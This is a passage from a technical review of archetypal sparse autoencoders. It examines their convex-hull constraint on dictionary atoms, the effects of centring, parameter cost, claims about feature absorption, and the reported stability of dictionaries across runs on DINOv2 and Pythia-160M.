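5. Calculate the gradients and update the encoder, W and Λ.

The update in step 5 does not enforce the constraints, so it can leave W with negative entries or rows that do not sum to one. Steps 1 and 2 of the next pass correct this. The general technique is called projected gradient descent.

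The centroids influence training through the gradients. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to atom i, so the loss falls fastest when the atom moves in the direction −gᵢ. The gradient for row i of Λ is also gᵢ, as it would be for an atom in a free decoder. The gradient for the weight wᵢⱼ is the dot product of gᵢ and the centroid cⱼ, so ordinary gradient descent raises wᵢⱼ if cⱼ points towards −gᵢ and lowers it if cⱼ points the other way. Before the correction in step 1, a gradient step of size η on W moves the atom by −ηgᵢCᵀC. The atom therefore moves fastest along directions in which the centroids have large components, and changes to W cannot move it in a direction perpendicular to every centroid.

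The code carries out steps 1 and 2 outside the gradient calculation, so weights of exactly zero still receive a gradient and an atom can take on new centroids during training. Nearly all the weights start at zero. If the ReLU were part of the gradient calculation, these weights could never grow, because PyTorch gives the ReLU a gradient of zero at an input of zero.

The appendix describes step 1 as a projection onto the simplex, but it does not generally give the nearest point in the simplex. For example, if a row of W is (0.9, 0.3, −0.1) after an update, step 1 turns it into (0.75, 0.25, 0), whereas the nearest point is (0.8, 0.2, 0). The simpler rule has the advantage that dividing a row by its sum changes the length of the average but not its direction, and the codes can compensate for a change in length.

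### One atom by hand

Now let the three pins be centroids, c₁ = (4, 1), c₂ = (1, 4) and c₃ = (3, 3), and use the same row of W. Without relaxation, the atom is

0.75·(4, 1) + 0.25·(1, 4) + 0·(3, 3) = (3.25, 1.75).

This point is on the edge of the triangle, between the first two centroids. An activation at (6.5, 3.5) is well outside the triangle, but the SAE can reproduce it exactly with a code of 2.

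For the relaxed version, suppose the row of Λ after the same update is (1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. If δ is 1, step 2 halves the offset to (0.6, −0.8), and the atom becomes (3.85, 0.95). If δ is 0.1, the offset shrinks to (0.06, −0.08).

| Version | Offset | Atom | Angle to the horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation | (0, 0) | (3.25, 1.75) | 28.3° |
| δ = 0.1 | (0.06, −0.08) | (3.31, 1.67) | 26.8° |
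| δ = 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | (3.85, 0.95) | 13.9° |

With δ = 1, the atom has moved by a full unit but is only 0.14 outside the triangle, because most of the offset runs along the edge. So δ is an upper limit on an atom's distance from the hull, and the actual distance can be much smaller. The move still gives the atom a direction that no average of the three centroids can have, since the lowest angle such an average can reach is 14.0°, at (4, 1).

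### The first dictionary

The code initializes W as an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and sets Λ to zero. The first atom therefore starts as the first centroid, the second as the second, and so on. In the example above, the initial dictionary would be (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3). If there are more centroids than atoms, the extra centroids start with no weight in any atom but can gain some during training. The encoder starts from random weights, but two runs that share C start with identical decoders, which affects what we can conclude if they agree after training.

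This scheme needs at least as many centroids as atoms. With fewer, some rows of the identity matrix are all zeros, and step 1 would divide zero by zero. Setting δ to zero causes the same problem in step 2, because Λ also starts at zero. A strict A-SAE therefore has to leave Λ out or guard against the division. *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, the software library documentation from Harvard's Kempner Institute, where several of the method's developers work, gives examples with 10,000 atoms and only 1,000 points. The printed code would need a change to run them.

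Papers on later RA-SAEs describe initialization differently. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomly initialized dictionary, trained on DINOv2 to study how the model represents images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports Xavier/Glorot initialization, a standard way of drawing random weights, for an RA-SAE with 32,000 atoms. Neither paper describes the initialization of the encoder and W separately, so it is unclear whether the decoders began as lists of centroids. Anyone comparing separate runs of these models would need to check the code.

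### The cost in parameters

W has n′ weights for each atom, whereas a free decoder has d. The constraint therefore multiplies the number of trainable decoder weights by n′/d, before counting Λ, which is as large as a free decoder. The table compares three sets of experiments on activations of width 768:

| Experiments | Atoms | Centroids | Weights in W | Weights in a free decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
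| *Archetypal SAE*, DINOv2 (default size) | 3,840 | 32,000 | 123 million | 2.9 million |
| Brzozowski and Chung, Pythia-160M | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 3.1 million |
| *Into the Rabbit Hull*, DINOv2 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 4.1 billion | 25 million |

In the largest of these, W has 167 times as many weights as a free decoder and about 50 times as many as the model under study, the base version of DINOv2, which has roughly 86 million. At four bytes per weight, W takes up 16 gigabytes. Adam, the optimizer in that experiment, keeps two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 49 gigabytes, not counting the gradients.

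Multiplying W by C also takes time. If the software treats both as ordinary dense matrices, the product requires 32,000 × 128,000 × 768 multiplications, or about 3.1 trillion, as many as decoding 128,000 activations with dense codes. The gradient for W needs a second product of this size. Neither product grows with the batch size, so larger batches need less of this work per activation.

Most of the weights are redundant. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points from the set. An atom of width 768 can therefore be written as a weighted average of at most 769 of the 128,000 centroids. Many different rows of W can also produce the same atom. The centroids with the largest weights may therefore be an unreliable guide to what an atom means, since another run could reach the same atom with a different set.

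All of this overhead can be removed after training. When a user switches the SAE from training to evaluation, the Kempner Institute library combines W, C and Λ into a single k × d matrix, so decoding then takes the same amount of computation as in an ordinary SAE.

### A multiplier in the software

By default, the library also multiplies the dictionary by a trainable positive number, a step that is not in the published formula. According to the documentation, this places the atoms in the conical hull of the reference points instead of the convex hull. In the hand-worked example, a multiplier of 2 would turn the atom (3.25, 1.75) into (6.5, 3.5), which is far outside the triangle.

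For an atom with no offset, the multiplier adds no new directions, since it only replaces a large code with a long atom. It can make training easier when averaging has left the atoms much shorter than the activations. However, δ no longer limits the distance between the final atom and the hull. The guide to the complete models, the Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, advises users who want the atoms to stay closer to the hull to switch the multiplier off. A replication that uses the default settings therefore tests a looser constraint than the published one.

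## Which directions a confined atom can represent

Fel and colleagues wanted the constraint to keep atoms away from directions unrelated to real activations. How well it does this depends mainly on where the activations lie relative to the origin. If the activations all lie on one side of the origin, an atom cannot point in most directions. If the data are centred, so that their mean is at the origin, an atom can point in any direction and the constraint limits only its length.

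### Proposition E.1 and the drift argument

*Archetypal SAE* formalizes the geometry from the previous section in Proposition E.1, which states that the atoms lie in the data's convex hull and the reconstructions lie in its cone. The paper concludes that "no representational power is lost" when a smaller set C replaces the data, as long as C contains all the hull's corners.

That last claim compares a confined dictionary built from C with one built from the full data, not with a free decoder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that the reconstructions of SAEs in general form a cone. The archetypal constraint adds that this cone must fit inside the cone of the data, which is a severe restriction if the data's cone is narrow and no restriction if it is the whole space.

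To explain why free atoms might leave the data's cone, Fel and colleagues look at the gradient of the reconstruction loss. Gradient descent changes a free dictionary in proportion to

ZᵀA − ZᵀZD.

The first term adds to each atom the activations on which it fires, weighted by its codes, which pulls the atom into the data's cone. The second term subtracts atoms from one another according to how strongly their codes occur together, so it depends on the current dictionary and therefore on the random initialization. Fel and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the second term can dominate in high dimensions, which would carry atoms away from the data and make the result depend on the seed.

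The argument looks weaker when we put the two terms back together. Their sum is Zᵀ(A − ZD), so each atom moves towards whatever the SAE has failed to reconstruct in the activations on which that atom fires. Suppose an atom pointing along (1, 1) already reconstructs the pin at (4, 1) from the earlier examples as (2.5, 2.5), leaving an error of (1.5, −1.5). A second atom that fires on this pin will move towards that error, which is well outside the cone of the three pins. The direction is still related to the data, because it is what distinguishes this pin from an even mixture of the two coordinates.

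The second term even counteracts one kind of drift. If the atoms start with components perpendicular to every activation, the first term cannot change those components, and the second shrinks them (leaving aside the rescaling of atoms to length one). A dead atom keeps its random starting direction, but the TopK SAE that Fel and colleagues tested on DINOv2 had essentially no dead atoms. Free atoms do leave the data's cone, but often because a difference between activations is useful for reconstruction, which doesn't establish whether people can interpret that difference.

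### Data on one side of the origin

The three pins at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3) have their mean at about (2.67, 2.67), which is 3.77 from the origin. Each pin has a component of at least 3.54 in the direction of the mean. Every atom is a weighted average of the pins, so it also has a component of at least 3.54 in that direction, whatever weights training produces. The atoms can only point in directions between 14.0° and 76.0°, about a sixth of the full circle.

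The excluded share of directions is far larger in high dimensions. A round cone whose edge is 80° from its axis fills most of a half-space in three dimensions, but in 768 dimensions it contains fewer than one in a million of all directions, because two random directions there are almost always close to perpendicular.

Now suppose the horizontal coordinate measures one feature and the vertical coordinate another, so both features are present at every pin. The purest available atom for the horizontal feature is (4, 1), which still includes a quarter as much of the vertical one. Removing the vertical part would require a negative weight on some pin, which the constraint forbids. Archetypal analysis fails in the same way when data are not separable. A constant offset is an extreme case, since it acts like a feature that is present in every activation. A free decoder could include the atom (1,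 0), although training might not find it if the two features almost always occur together.

Brzozowski and Chung measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of real centroids. Without centring, it was 0.362 for layer 6 of Pythia-160M and 0.298 for DINOv2. After centring, it was close to zero for both. They describe the uncentred centroids as lying in a narrow cone around the mean, but the cone seems fairly wide. An average pairwise cosine of 0.362 implies an average cosine of about 0.60 between the centroids and their common direction, or an angle of about 53°. For DINOv2, the angle is about 57°.

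These averages do not settle whether the constraint excludes any directions, because the shape of the cone depends on the most extreme centroids. A few centroids on the far side of the origin could widen it to the whole space. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports pairs of atoms in one large dictionary that point in nearly opposite directions. No two atoms can be exact opposites if all the reference points lie on the same side of the origin, so these pairs are some indirect evidence that a few centroids did widen the cone, or that the data were centred.

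### Centred data

Subtracting the mean from the three pins moves them to about (1.33, −1.67), (−1.67, 1.33) and (0.33, 0.33), so their triangle now contains the origin. One sixth of the first pin plus five sixths of the third gives (0.5, 0), an atom for the horizontal feature alone. The vertical parts cancel because the first pin is below the average on the vertical feature and the third is above it, which gives them opposite signs after centring.

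The same is true in any number of dimensions. The following proof is original to this report. It assumes that the activations have a mean of zero and that the centroids c₁, c₂, … span the space, so every vector is a weighted sum of them, where the weights may be negative. Let nⱼ be the number of activations in cluster j.

1. Each centroid is the average of its cluster, so nⱼcⱼ is the sum of the activations in that cluster. Adding these sums over all clusters gives the sum of all the activations, which is zero. Therefore n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … = 0.
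2. Choose any direction v. Because the centroids span the space, v = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … for some numbers βⱼ, which may be negative.
3. Add t times the sum in step 1. This changes nothing, since that sum is zero, so v = (β₁ + tn₁)c₁ + (β₂ + tn₂)c₂ + …. Every nⱼ is positive, so a large enough t makes every weight positive.
4. Divide by the total of the weights, s. The point v/s is a weighted average of the centroids and has the same direction as v.

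The hull therefore contains an atom in every direction, and the cone of the centroids is the whole space.

The ideas behind the proof are standard. In the vocabulary of *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (2026), which credits Davis with developing the theory, step 1 is a strictly positive relation and the centroids positively span the space. *Simple Complexity Analysis of Simplified Direct Search* (2014), a paper on optimization, states that a finite set of non-zero vectors positively spans the space exactly when its convex hull contains a small ball around the origin.

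Because the hull contains that ball, an A-SAE on centred data can match any free TopK SAE with atoms of length one exactly, even without relaxation. Let r be the radius of the ball or 1, whichever is smaller. Shrinking every atom of the free SAE to length r puts it in the hull, and dividing the encoder's weights and biases by r multiplies every code by 1/r. The SAE still selects the same K atoms for each activation, and its reconstructions are identical. If an A-SAE and a free SAE reconstruct the data differently after training, the cause must therefore lie in how training proceeds.

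The two assumptions are usually easy to meet. Spanning 768 dimensions takes at least 769 centroids when their weighted sum is zero, and the published experiments at that width used thousands. If the activations lie in a smaller subspace, the result applies to the directions within it. If the centroids are computed from a sample or k-means stops early, their weighted sum may not be exactly zero, but the conclusion still holds as long as the origin remains inside the hull.

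Brzozowski and Chung centred their activations and used 4,096 centroids on Pythia-160M, so their atoms could probably point in any direction. The standardization that Fel and colleagues describe would have had the same effect. The public code omits that step, so running it on raw activations may restrict which directions the atoms can represent.

### The limit on length

An atom can point in some directions only if it is very short. Suppose there are 1,536 centroids, one at distance 1 from the origin in each direction along each of the 768 axes. Their cone is the whole space, so an atom can point in any direction, and an atom along an axis can have length 1. The longest atom along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, gives each of the 768 positive centroids a weight of 1/768. Its coordinates are all 1/768, so its length is 1/√768, or about 0.036. Reconstructing a diagonal activation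 of length 1 with this atom requires a code of 27.7.

The diagonal is the worst case, but most directions are nearly as bad. For a typical random direction in this example, the longest atom is about 0.045 long.

Adding centroids enlarges the hull only slowly. *About the isotropy constant of random convex sets* (2007) studies the convex hull of m random points on the unit sphere in n dimensions, together with their opposites. With high probability, this hull contains a ball with a radius proportional to √(log(m/n)/n), provided that m is a large enough multiple of n. In 768 dimensions, going from 32,000 to 128,000 points increases this radius by only 17%. Doubling the radius at 32,000 points would take about 2.3 billion points. Real centroids are neither random nor equally long, so these figures are only a rough guide.

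In principle, larger codes make up for shorter atoms, but differences in length can matter in training. A TopK SAE selects atoms by the size of their codes, so if atoms differ greatly in length, the largest code may not belong to the atom that contributes most to the reconstruction. The direction of a short atom is also much more sensitive to changes in its weights. In the example with centroids on the axes, moving 5% of the diagonal atom's weight to a single centroid turns the atom by 54°. Moving 5% of the weight of an atom located at a centroid to a centroid on another axis turns it by only 3°.

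This imbalance matters more because each atom usually starts on a centroid. To reach a direction like the diagonal, training must spread the atom's weight over hundreds of centroids whose other components cancel. So atoms may tend to stay close to the centroids, even though the constraint permits every direction.

An atom made by such cancellation can also lie in the hull without resembling any real activation. The middle of a hull in 768 dimensions can be almost empty. If activations have a length of about 28 and the atom has a length of 1, the atom is at least about 27 away from all of them, even though it is a weighted average of data points.

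Measurements by Fel and colleagues suggest that trained RA-SAEs use only part of the freedom the constraint leaves them. They report each dictionary's stable rank, which is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the largest part of it that lies along a single direction. For 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, the stable rank was 5.89 for an RA-SAE and 141.6 for a TopK SAE, so a single direction accounts for 17% of the total squared length in the RA-SAE and 0.7% in the TopK SAE. A common mean would produce this pattern, but so would atoms that point both ways along one dominant direction. The hull constraint may not be the cause, since semi-NMF, whose atoms are unconstrained, had a stable rank of 5.38.

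### Rare and extreme features

Replacing activations with centroids can make rare features harder for an atom to represent. In the DINOv2 experiments by Fel and colleagues, each centroid averages roughly 7,800 activations. Suppose a feature adds 10 units in some direction to 100 activations, and all of them fall into one cluster of 7,800 whose other members lack the feature. The feature then adds only 10 × 100/7,800, or about 0.13 units, to the centroid. The centroid's other components, which come from whatever its members have in common, will usually be much larger.

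K-means gives the 100 activations their own centroid if this saves enough squared distance. Separating a small group of m activations from the rest of its cluster saves about mg², where g is the distance between the averages of the two parts. For this feature, the saving is about 10,000, the same as for 10,000 activations at a distance of 1. K-means can therefore preserve a rare feature if it is strong enough, but it tends to absorb rare features of moderate strength into larger clusters. This fits Fel and colleagues' description of k-means as capturing the data's "most frequent patterns".

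On uncentred data, the averaging can permanently prevent atoms from representing some directions. If k-means puts the pins at (4, 1) and (3, 3) in one cluster, their centroid is (3.5, 2). The lowest angle an atom can reach then rises from 14.0° to 29.7°, because the hull no longer includes the corner at (4, 1), which was the closest point in the data to a pure example of the horizontal feature.

On centred data, an atom can still point in the direction of a rare feature as long as the centroids span the space. That atom may have to be short, however, because its weights must cancel everything else in the centroids that contain the feature. The initialization doesn't help, because no atom starts near the feature. The same is true of a free decoder with random initial atoms, but its training doesn't have to find a mixture of centroids that cancels everything else.

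### How far δ can turn an atom

δ limits how far an atom can move from its weighted average, so the effect of δ on direction depends on the atom's length. An offset of length δ can turn an atom of length L by at most arcsin(δ/L) when L > δ.

If each of 768 coordinates has a variance of 1, as it does after standardization, a typical activation has a length of √768, or about 27.7. For an atom of that length, δ = 1 allows a turn of only about 2°. The atom in the previous section's hand-worked example turned by 14° with the same δ because its length was less than 4. Centroids are usually shorter than the activations they average, and mixtures of centroids are shorter still, so the actual limit varies from atom to atom:

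| Length of the atom before the offset | Largest turn with δ = 0.1 | Largest turn with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 27.7 | 0.2° | 2.1° |
| 10 | 0.6° | 5.7° |
| 2 | 2.9° | 30° |
| 0.5 | 11.5° | any direction |

On centred data, even a tiny δ lets an atom point in any direction. If each centroid's weight is proportional to the size of its cluster, the weighted average is the mean of the data, which is zero. The atom is then just its offset, which can point anywhere. Its length is at most δ, so with δ = 0.01 its codes would have to be very large, and training is unlikely to find it from the usual initialization.

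The effect of δ therefore depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying all activations by 10 while keeping δ fixed makes the relaxation ten times smaller relative to them. Brzozowski and Chung also used δ = 1, but on Pythia-160M activations that they centred without rescaling, so their atoms may have been able to turn much more or much less than atoms trained on standardized DINOv2 data. The ratio of δ to the typical length of a centroid would be easier to compare between experiments.

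### Do confined atoms blend related concepts?

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiPACE* that the constraint makes an SAE more likely to merge related concepts. They study feature absorption, which they define as the collapse of a parent concept, such as fruit, and its children, such as apple, banana and pear, into a shared direction.

Their artificial data have a parent direction v, which is a unit vector, and M children. Child i has the direction uᵢ = v + αrᵢ, where the rᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to v and to one another. The number α controls how much the children differ. Each child is active independently with probability p, and an activation is the sum of the active children's directions. The SAE is trained to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for every non-zero code.

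When m children are active, Zhang and colleagues compare two strategies. With one atom per child, the error is zero and the cost is λm. With a single atom for the parent, the SAE loses the differences between the children, and the cost is α²m + λ. The parent atom is cheaper when λ exceeds

α²m/(m − 1).

For archetypal SAEs, they propose a lower threshold. They assume that a confined atom for one child must include parts of its siblings, which raises the error of the first strategy from zero to α²m · (m/M). The threshold then becomes

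α²m(1 − m/M)/(m − 1).

For example, when M = 8, m = 2 and α² = 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.375. With a penalty of λ = 0.4, a free dictionary does better with separate atoms, which give a loss of 0.8, than with the parent atom, which gives 0.9. The assumed contamination raises the loss for separate atoms to 0.925, so the parent atom becomes the better choice.

Zhang and colleagues present this result as a heuristic, and its premise often fails on their own data. They say that a confined atom of length one cannot be a pure child. But when exactly one child is active, the activation is uᵢ itself, so uᵢ is a data point and lies in the hull. When no child is active, the activation is zero, so the hull also contains every shorter vector in the direction of uᵢ, including the one of length one. With their settings of p = 0.3 and 20,000 samples, the expected numbers of such activations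 are:

| Children in the family | Samples with only one given child active | Samples with no child active |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 494 | 1,153 |
| 16 | 28 | 66 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For a family of 8 or 16 children, an A-SAE built from the samples themselves can almost certainly represent every child exactly. In a family of 32, most children never appear alone, so an A-SAE trained on uncentred data cannot represent their pure directions, as in the example with the pins. Centring the data makes this possible if the samples span the family's directions.

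The contamination could also come from the centroids. A family of 8 can produce only 256 different activations, so 256 well-placed centroids would keep them all separate, but far fewer would force k-means to average siblings together. The amount of blending should then depend on the number of centroids, which the formula does not include.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the shift disappears as families grow, which is true if the number of active children stays fixed. In their data, that number grows with the family, and m/M stays near p. With p = 0.3, the formula lowers the threshold by roughly 30% for families of any size.

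The experimental support is thin. Zhang and colleagues checked the original threshold in 30 synthetic settings by comparing the costs of the two strategies, and it was accurate to within 15% in all of them. They state that synthetic tests also confirmed the archetypal shift, but they give no numbers. For real activations, they report in a figure caption that an archetypal SAE on Pythia-160M "collapses" to an absorption score of 1. They calculate this score by giving the SAE examples that each contain one child word from a family, such as "apple" or "banana", and recording which atom has the largest code. The score is the share of examples in which the family's most common top atom has the largest code, so a score of 1 means that the same atom has the largest code in every example.

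The formula does not clearly predict this result. If only one child is active, separate atoms give a lower loss than a parent atom for any penalty λ, even with the assumed contamination. The SAE could still lack separate atoms if several siblings were usually active together in its training data. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they trained it, give the number of centroids or δ, or say whether they centred the activations. The whole project used less than two GPU-hours, so the SAE may also have had little training.

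The score can mislead because it compares codes, and a short atom needs larger codes than a long one to make the same contribution. In a preregistered test of their theory on a standard TopK SAE, Zhang and colleagues predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the threshold and this score but found +0.41, which they attribute largely to an effect of family size. A score of 1 could also mean that a single atom, perhaps one close to an uncentred mean, had the largest code for every word in the test. Counting how many different atoms have the largest code across the 50 families would show whether the SAE had merged siblings or failed to train.

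## The reported gain in agreement between runs

On DINOv2 activations, Fel and colleagues report a matched cosine score of 0.927 for an RA-SAE with 2,000 atoms and 0.542 for a TopK SAE of the same size. A shared mean in the data could explain only a small part of this gap. But the score doesn't show how many atoms recur, and the accompanying theorem doesn't prove that separate runs converge.

### Four runs on ImageNet

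Fel and colleagues trained their dictionaries on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They compared the agreement between runs on four vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT and ConvNeXt), at five levels of sparsity for each. One pass over the images gave 250 million activations from DINOv2 and 60 million from ConvNeXt, which uses a coarser 7 × 7 grid. Training lasted 50 passes, or about 12.5 billion activations for each DINOv2 dictionary, counting repeats. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens, so short training probably doesn't explain the low TopK score.

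Each method was run four times on the same data with different random seeds. For a TopK SAE, the seed changes the initial atoms. If the RA-SAE runs shared the same centroids, as they do in the public code, they began from identical dictionaries.

These are the scores for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms:

| Method | Where atoms may lie | Matched cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | anywhere | 0.539 |
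| TopK SAE | anywhere | 0.542 |
| L1 SAE | anywhere | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | anywhere | 0.925 |
| RA-SAE | in or near the hull | 0.927 |
| Convex NMF | in the hull | 0.933 |

Four runs make six pairs of dictionaries, but Fel and colleagues report only one score per method, not the spread across pairs. The small differences among the last three rows may therefore be due to chance. The RA-SAE stands out because it combines this level of agreement with an R² close to that of the TopK SAE.

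Semi-NMF's atoms can lie anywhere, yet it scores about as high as the RA-SAE. High agreement therefore does not require confining the atoms, at least when the method optimizes its codes directly instead of using an encoder.

Agreement between runs is higher for the L1 SAE than for the TopK SAE. Paulo and Belrose found the same order on language models, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Sparsity may be part of the explanation. Fel and colleagues describe the dictionaries in this comparison as 90% sparse, which for a TopK SAE with 2,000 atoms means a K of 200. Brzozowski and Chung used a K of 20 on Pythia-160M, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as K rose. The RA-SAE had the same sparsity as the TopK SAE, so comparing them is fair in this respect, but a TopK SAE with a smaller K might well have scored above 0.542.

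Fel and colleagues also altered 5% or 10% of the data and saw a similar trend. They give no separate scores for this test and don't say whether they recalculated the centroids. If they kept the old ones, the RA-SAE's reference points did not change. Even recalculated centroids might barely have moved, because randomly dropping 10% of a cluster's roughly 7,800 activations shifts its centroid by about 0.4% of the centroid's typical distance from the cluster's members. A new random start for k-means could move the centroids much further, since k-means also has local minima.

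### What an average near 0.5 can show

In their blog post, Fel and colleagues write that retraining "replaces almost half of the learned concepts" with completely different ones. They had earlier presented this reading of a score near 0.5 as a first approximation, but the post omits that qualification.

The average cosine doesn't determine how many atoms have a close match in another run, since every atom could have a partner 60° away. The TopK score of 0.542 is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 77% of atoms passing the threshold of 0.7 from Paulo and Belrose's test. No atom passes if every pair has a cosine of 0.542, while 77% pass if that share of the pairs has a cosine of exactly 0.7 and the rest have a cosine of zero.

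An example from Fel and colleagues doesn't fit the picture of a dictionary half kept and half replaced between runs. They report that a TopK atom, the second most important for the class "rabbit" in one run, had no counterpart in another. But the two atoms they compared have a cosine of 0.58, an angle of about 55°. Two random directions in 768 dimensions seldom have a cosine above 0.1, so these atoms have a good deal in common, although they are clearly not the same.

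The half-and-half reading could still be roughly right for DINOv2. Paulo and Belrose found two separate groups of cosines on Pythia-160M. *Research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, an earlier post about a small language model, also found two groups when it measured each atom's highest cosine with any atom in another dictionary. Checking this for DINOv2 would take a histogram of the matched cosines, which Fel and colleagues do not include. They list a "max cosine" of 0.993 for the TopK SAE, but that is the single best pair out of four million, so it shows only that at least one atom recurs almost exactly.

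High averages are more informative, because no cosine can exceed 1. A score of 0.927 means at least 76% of the RA-SAE's atoms have a partner with a cosine of 0.7 or more. If fewer did, the average would be below 0.927 even if all of those atoms matched their partners perfectly.

Unrelated dictionaries would still score above 0, because the best pairing always includes some accidental similarity. Two unrelated sets of 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would score a little over 0.1, and directions concentrated in fewer dimensions would score higher. Fel and colleagues nevertheless describe a score of 0 as the case in which every concept is specific to its seed.

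### Proposition E.2

Fel and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem, Proposition E.2 (F.2 in Fel and colleagues' conference version). Let A and A′ be two data sets of the same size with ‖A − A′‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Let D = WA and D′ = W′A′ be archetypal dictionaries built from them, each with k atoms. Then

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k·ε + 2√k·min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖).

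The proof splits the difference between the dictionaries into two parts:

D − D′ = W(A − A′) + (W − W′)A′.

1. The first part is the effect of changing the data while keeping the weights. The rows of W are non-negative and sum to one, so multiplying by W can enlarge a matrix by a factor of at most √k. This part is therefore at most √k·ε.
2. The second part is the effect of changing the weights. W and W′ each have a norm of at most √k, so their difference has a norm of at most 2√k, and the product is at most 2√k·‖A′‖.

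Exchanging the roles of A and A′ gives the same bound with ‖A‖, and the proposition takes the smaller of the two.

In the main experiment, only the seed changed, so the two data sets are identical and ε is zero. The first term of the bound is then zero, which leaves 2√k·‖A‖. This follows from the triangle inequality alone. A weighted average of activations is never longer than the longest activation, which is never longer than ‖A‖. A dictionary of k such atoms therefore has a norm of at most √k·‖A‖, and two such dictionaries are at most 2√k·‖A‖ apart. The bound holds for every pair of dictionaries in the hull, however much they differ.

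The three pins at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 3) form a triangle. If one run places both atoms of a two-atom dictionary at (4, 1) and another places both at (1, 4), the dictionaries are 6 apart, which is the greatest distance possible between two-atom dictionaries in this triangle. The proposition gives an upper bound of 20.4.

With real data the bound is much looser, because ‖A‖ grows with the number of activations. For 250 million standardized DINOv2 activations, ‖A‖ is about 438,000, and the bound for 3,840 atoms is about 54 million. Even without the bound, two dictionaries can't be more than about 3,400 apart if no atom is longer than a typical activation. Using centroids in place of the full data makes the bound smaller, but it is still looser than this limit.

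The free decoder also has a simple bound, although Fel and colleagues see none as simple as their own. Their formulation of the SAE problem requires every free atom to have length one, so any two free dictionaries of k atoms are within 2√k of each other, or 124 for 3,840 atoms. This bound is as uninformative as theirs about whether two runs agree.

The first term does show that if two runs ended with the same weights, a small change in the data would cause only a small change in the dictionary. But training determines the weights, and the proposition allows W and W′ to be any weights that satisfy the constraint. A proof of convergence would have to show that training from different starting points leads to similar dictionaries. A general proof seems unlikely, given how often Cutler and Breiman's algorithm ended in different local minima on small data sets. The proposition also compares atoms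 in their given order, so two dictionaries with the same atoms in a different order count as far apart, whereas the experiment's matched cosine score treats them as identical.

### How a shared mean raises the score

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a dot product of 8, and each has a length of √10, so their cosine is 0.8. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The distance between the vectors is unchanged, and the high similarity came entirely from the coordinate they shared.

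Brzozowski and Chung call this the "galaxy-far-away" effect. Seen from Earth, all the stars in a distant galaxy lie in nearly the same direction, even if they are far from one another. If the activations have a large mean, their centroids all point roughly in its direction, and so do the atoms of an archetypal SAE that stay near those centroids. Two such atoms can have a high cosine similarity without representing similar things.

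(The formula in *Archetypal SAE* lets the pairing reverse an atom's sign, so it would count (0, 1) and (0, −1) as a perfect match. The Kempner Institute's software library describes its matching function as based on cosine distance, which normally treats opposite atoms as maximally different.)

Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine between centroids of 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160M. Centring lowered these to −0.001 and 0.002. Their DINOv2 activations came only from images of rabbits, which are probably more alike than ImageNet images in general, so 0.298 may be too high for Fel and colleagues' data.

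Whether the effect applies to the published scores depends on whether Fel and colleagues standardized the activations. Their paper describes this step, but the public code omits it. Brzozowski and Chung conclude in their main text that the reported scores lack this correction, but in their appendix they say this only of the scores in the notebook. The narrower claim is better supported. Fel and colleagues state in the conference version that they trained all their SAEs with the library, but they could have standardized the activations before passing them to it. We therefore can't determine from the public code whether they did so for the ImageNet runs.

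### How much of the gap the mean could explain

Neither paper estimates the size of the effect on the RA-SAE's score, but a simple model gives a rough figure. Suppose that the activations were not centred and that every atom, scaled to length one, has the same component along one common direction. Let c be the cosine that this component alone gives to two otherwise unrelated atoms. If the remaining parts of two matched atoms have a cosine of ρ, the atoms themselves have a cosine of

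c + (1 − c)ρ.

With c = 0.298, the common component changes the cosine as follows:

| Cosine without the common component | Cosine with it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.298 |
| 0.25 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 |
| 0.9 | 0.930 |

Unrelated atoms gain about 0.30, which is the bias that Brzozowski and Chung describe. Atoms that already match well gain very little. Applying the correction to the RA-SAE's score gives ρ = (0.927 − 0.298)/(1 − 0.298), or about 0.90. If the activations were standardized as the paper describes, 0.927 needs no correction for a mean offset. The correction changes the score by only about 0.03, while the gap between the RA-SAE and the TopK SAE is 0.385. To lower the RA-SAE's score to the TopK SAE's 0.542, c would have to be about 0.84.

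This estimate subtracts a common component from dictionaries that are already trained. Training on centred activations could produce different atoms and change the score in other ways. Brzozowski and Chung trained on centred activations from the public notebook's images of rabbits. Their archetypal SAEs had a matched cosine score of 0.757, compared with 0.567 for TopK SAEs with random initial atoms. On Pythia-160M, the scores were 0.830 and 0.800. So a gap remained after centring, although it was small on the language model. Brzozowski and Chung say that their main conclusion, which concerns the shared initial dictionary, does not depend on the problem with the mean.

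### Stable rank and coherence

Fel and colleagues also report that archetypal dictionaries have more internal structure than those of other SAEs. Their evidence includes two measures of how many directions a dictionary uses. The stable rank, introduced earlier, depends only on the strongest direction's share. The effective rank takes all directions into account, using the entropy of the dictionary's singular values, which measure its strength along a set of perpendicular directions. A dictionary that is equally strong in m directions and has no strength in any other has an effective rank of m.

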